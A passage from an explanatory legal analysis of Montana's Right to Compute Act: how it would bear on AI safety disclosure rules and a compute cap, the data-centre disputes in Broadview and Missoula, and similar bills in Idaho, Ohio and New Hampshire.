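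The wording leaves some doubt about when the test applies. The operative sentence in Montana Code Annotated's *Right to compute* (2025) covers restrictions on computing "which infringes on citizens' fundamental rights to property and free expression". A court might require a company to prove such an infringement separately, or it might treat every restriction on computing as one. The difference would matter to a public school that bans phones in class, for example. The legislature's findings support the broader reading, but judges decide what the state constitution means.

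### A Montana SB 53, and a Montana cap

If Montana copied SB 53 word for word and left the Right to Compute Act unchanged, a company challenging the new law would have to show that it restricts the common or intended use of computers. A duty to publish a safety framework or report an incident doesn't stop anyone from using computers. The company could cite the Act's treatment of a "condition" or a "test" as a government action, but even these count only if they restrict use. The company's best target would be the duty to follow its own framework, which might require it to halt a training run, though only under a rule it had written.

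If a court did find a restriction, the state would have to justify it. Preventing an incident that kills more than 50 people would surely be a compelling interest. That isn't one of the four interests the Act names, but the list is not exhaustive, and the preamble acknowledges that industry leaders themselves worry about high risks to public health and safety. Disclosure is also one of the mildest measures a state has. The company could still argue that the 10²⁶ threshold is badly tailored, because it covers harmless models and misses capable ones trained with less compute, but the copy would probably survive.

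New York's filing requirement burdens a company less, but it would be more vulnerable to a legal challenge because it puts a condition on the computing itself. Montana would struggle to show that a list of owners and addresses is demonstrably necessary to prevent a catastrophe.

A cap would be the hardest rule to defend under a right-to-compute law, because a ban on training above 10²⁶ FLOP clearly restricts the use of computers and would stop people with lawful aims. The state would have to prove that reporting requirements, security rules and tests for dangerous capabilities could not achieve the same goal. It would also have to explain how a cap in Montana would prevent a disaster when the developer could train the same model in Wyoming.

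It would be easier for Montana's legislature to exempt either law from the Act in a sentence, which it could do because an ordinary statute doesn't bind later legislatures. Cities, counties and state agencies can't do this, so the Act constrains them much more than it constrains the legislature.

The Montana Act does not affect the federal government either. Its definition of a government entity includes only the state and its subdivisions, and it disclaims any effect on federal law, which a state could not override anyway. If Congress enacted a cap to carry out a treaty, the cap would apply in Montana as in every other state. The Act therefore offers no protection against the caps that people have proposed.

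### Data centres in Broadview and Missoula

The Act has so far mainly affected where companies may put computers. *How MT's Right to Compute Act stymies data center regulation* (Vanderby, 2026) describes Quantica Infrastructure's plan for a 5,000-acre data centre at Broadview, in Yellowstone County. Residents worried about water and electricity prices, and more than 7,000 people signed a petition to require that two-thirds of the county's voters approve any data centre. The county commissioners were unsure whether they could legally regulate the project. Their chair, Mark Morse, said, "We don't know what we have the power to do."

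The exception for nuisances only partly helps the commissioners. Constant noise from cooling fans could be a nuisance at common law. Higher electricity bills probably aren't, so the commissioners would have to persuade a court that keeping bills down is an interest of the highest order.

In October 2026 the Missoula city council adopted an ordinance to keep data centres from expanding within the city, and CubCloud AI, a local company, sued. *Missoula AI company sues city over data center regulations* (Weiss, 2026) reports that the ordinance broadened the definition of a data centre to close what city staff called a "loophole". The old rules had allowed computing equipment that took up less than half of a building's floor area. CubCloud AI complied with them because it used about 20% of its space for computing, according to MATR's *CubCloud AI Challenges Missoula Data Center Zoning Rules*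 (2026). The new definition depends on how a business uses its equipment, regardless of floor area.

CubCloud sued Missoula on 4 November under the Right to Compute Act. The Goldwater Institute, a libertarian group from Arizona, represents it. *Missoula AI company sues city over data center restrictions* (Fairbanks, 2026) quotes the company's lawyer, Dave Roland, as saying the city considers data centres "the wrong type of business". He argues that a blanket ban covering a firm as small as CubCloud can't be narrowly tailored to noise, light or pollution. His argument is reasonable under this test, since the city could have limited noise directly. The city attorney said Missoula would defend the ordinance.

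No court appears to have interpreted the Act yet. The Missoula case could show how strictly judges will apply the test, but it may reveal little about AI safety laws, because the ordinance regulates land use and leaves CubCloud free to compute elsewhere. Public opinion in Montana may be moving away from the Act. A 2026 guest columnist in the Flathead Beacon has already requested a bill for the 2027 session that would ban large data centres statewide.

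### Bills in other states

Gizmodo's *Right-to-Compute Laws Are Spreading Across the US, as Electricity Bills Skyrocket* reports that Montana's law is nearly identical to a model bill from the American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), which drafts legislation for conservative state legislators. It also cites critics who compare such laws to "right-to-work" laws, which are also promoted in the name of individual freedom but, in the critics' view, mainly help large corporations. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, hoped that other states would copy Montana's law to counter "fear-based narratives" about AI.

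Other states have been slow to pass laws like Montana's. A bill in Idaho failed in committee, and legislators in South Dakota considered another. The proposed Ohio Right to Compute Act was still in a House committee in March 2026. Like Montana's law, it would limit regulation and require risk management for critical infrastructure controlled by AI.

New Hampshire came closest to joining Montana. Its House Bill 1124 based the right on privacy as well as property and expression, according to the text in the New Hampshire Liberty Alliance's *HB1124 (2026) Compare Changes* (2026). ALEC's advocacy arm and NetChoice, a trade group for internet companies, supported the bill. NetChoice's *New Hampshire HB 1124, The Right to Compute Act* (2026) praised it for "establishing a strict scrutiny standard". A House committee approved it 15 to 0, and the full House passed it by voice vote on 11 March 2026.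 After a Senate vote on 14 May, the bill went to interim study and did not become law, according to Citizens Count's *HB 1124 (2026)* (2026).

Three Republicans had also proposed an amendment to the New Hampshire constitution, under which "the right of individuals to use computation resources shall not be infringed". Unlike Montana's legislature, future New Hampshire legislatures could not have exempted their own laws from this right. The amendment had no exceptions for fraud, deepfakes or nuisances, so judges would have had to work out the limits. The House rejected it by voice vote on 7 January 2026, according to LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2026).
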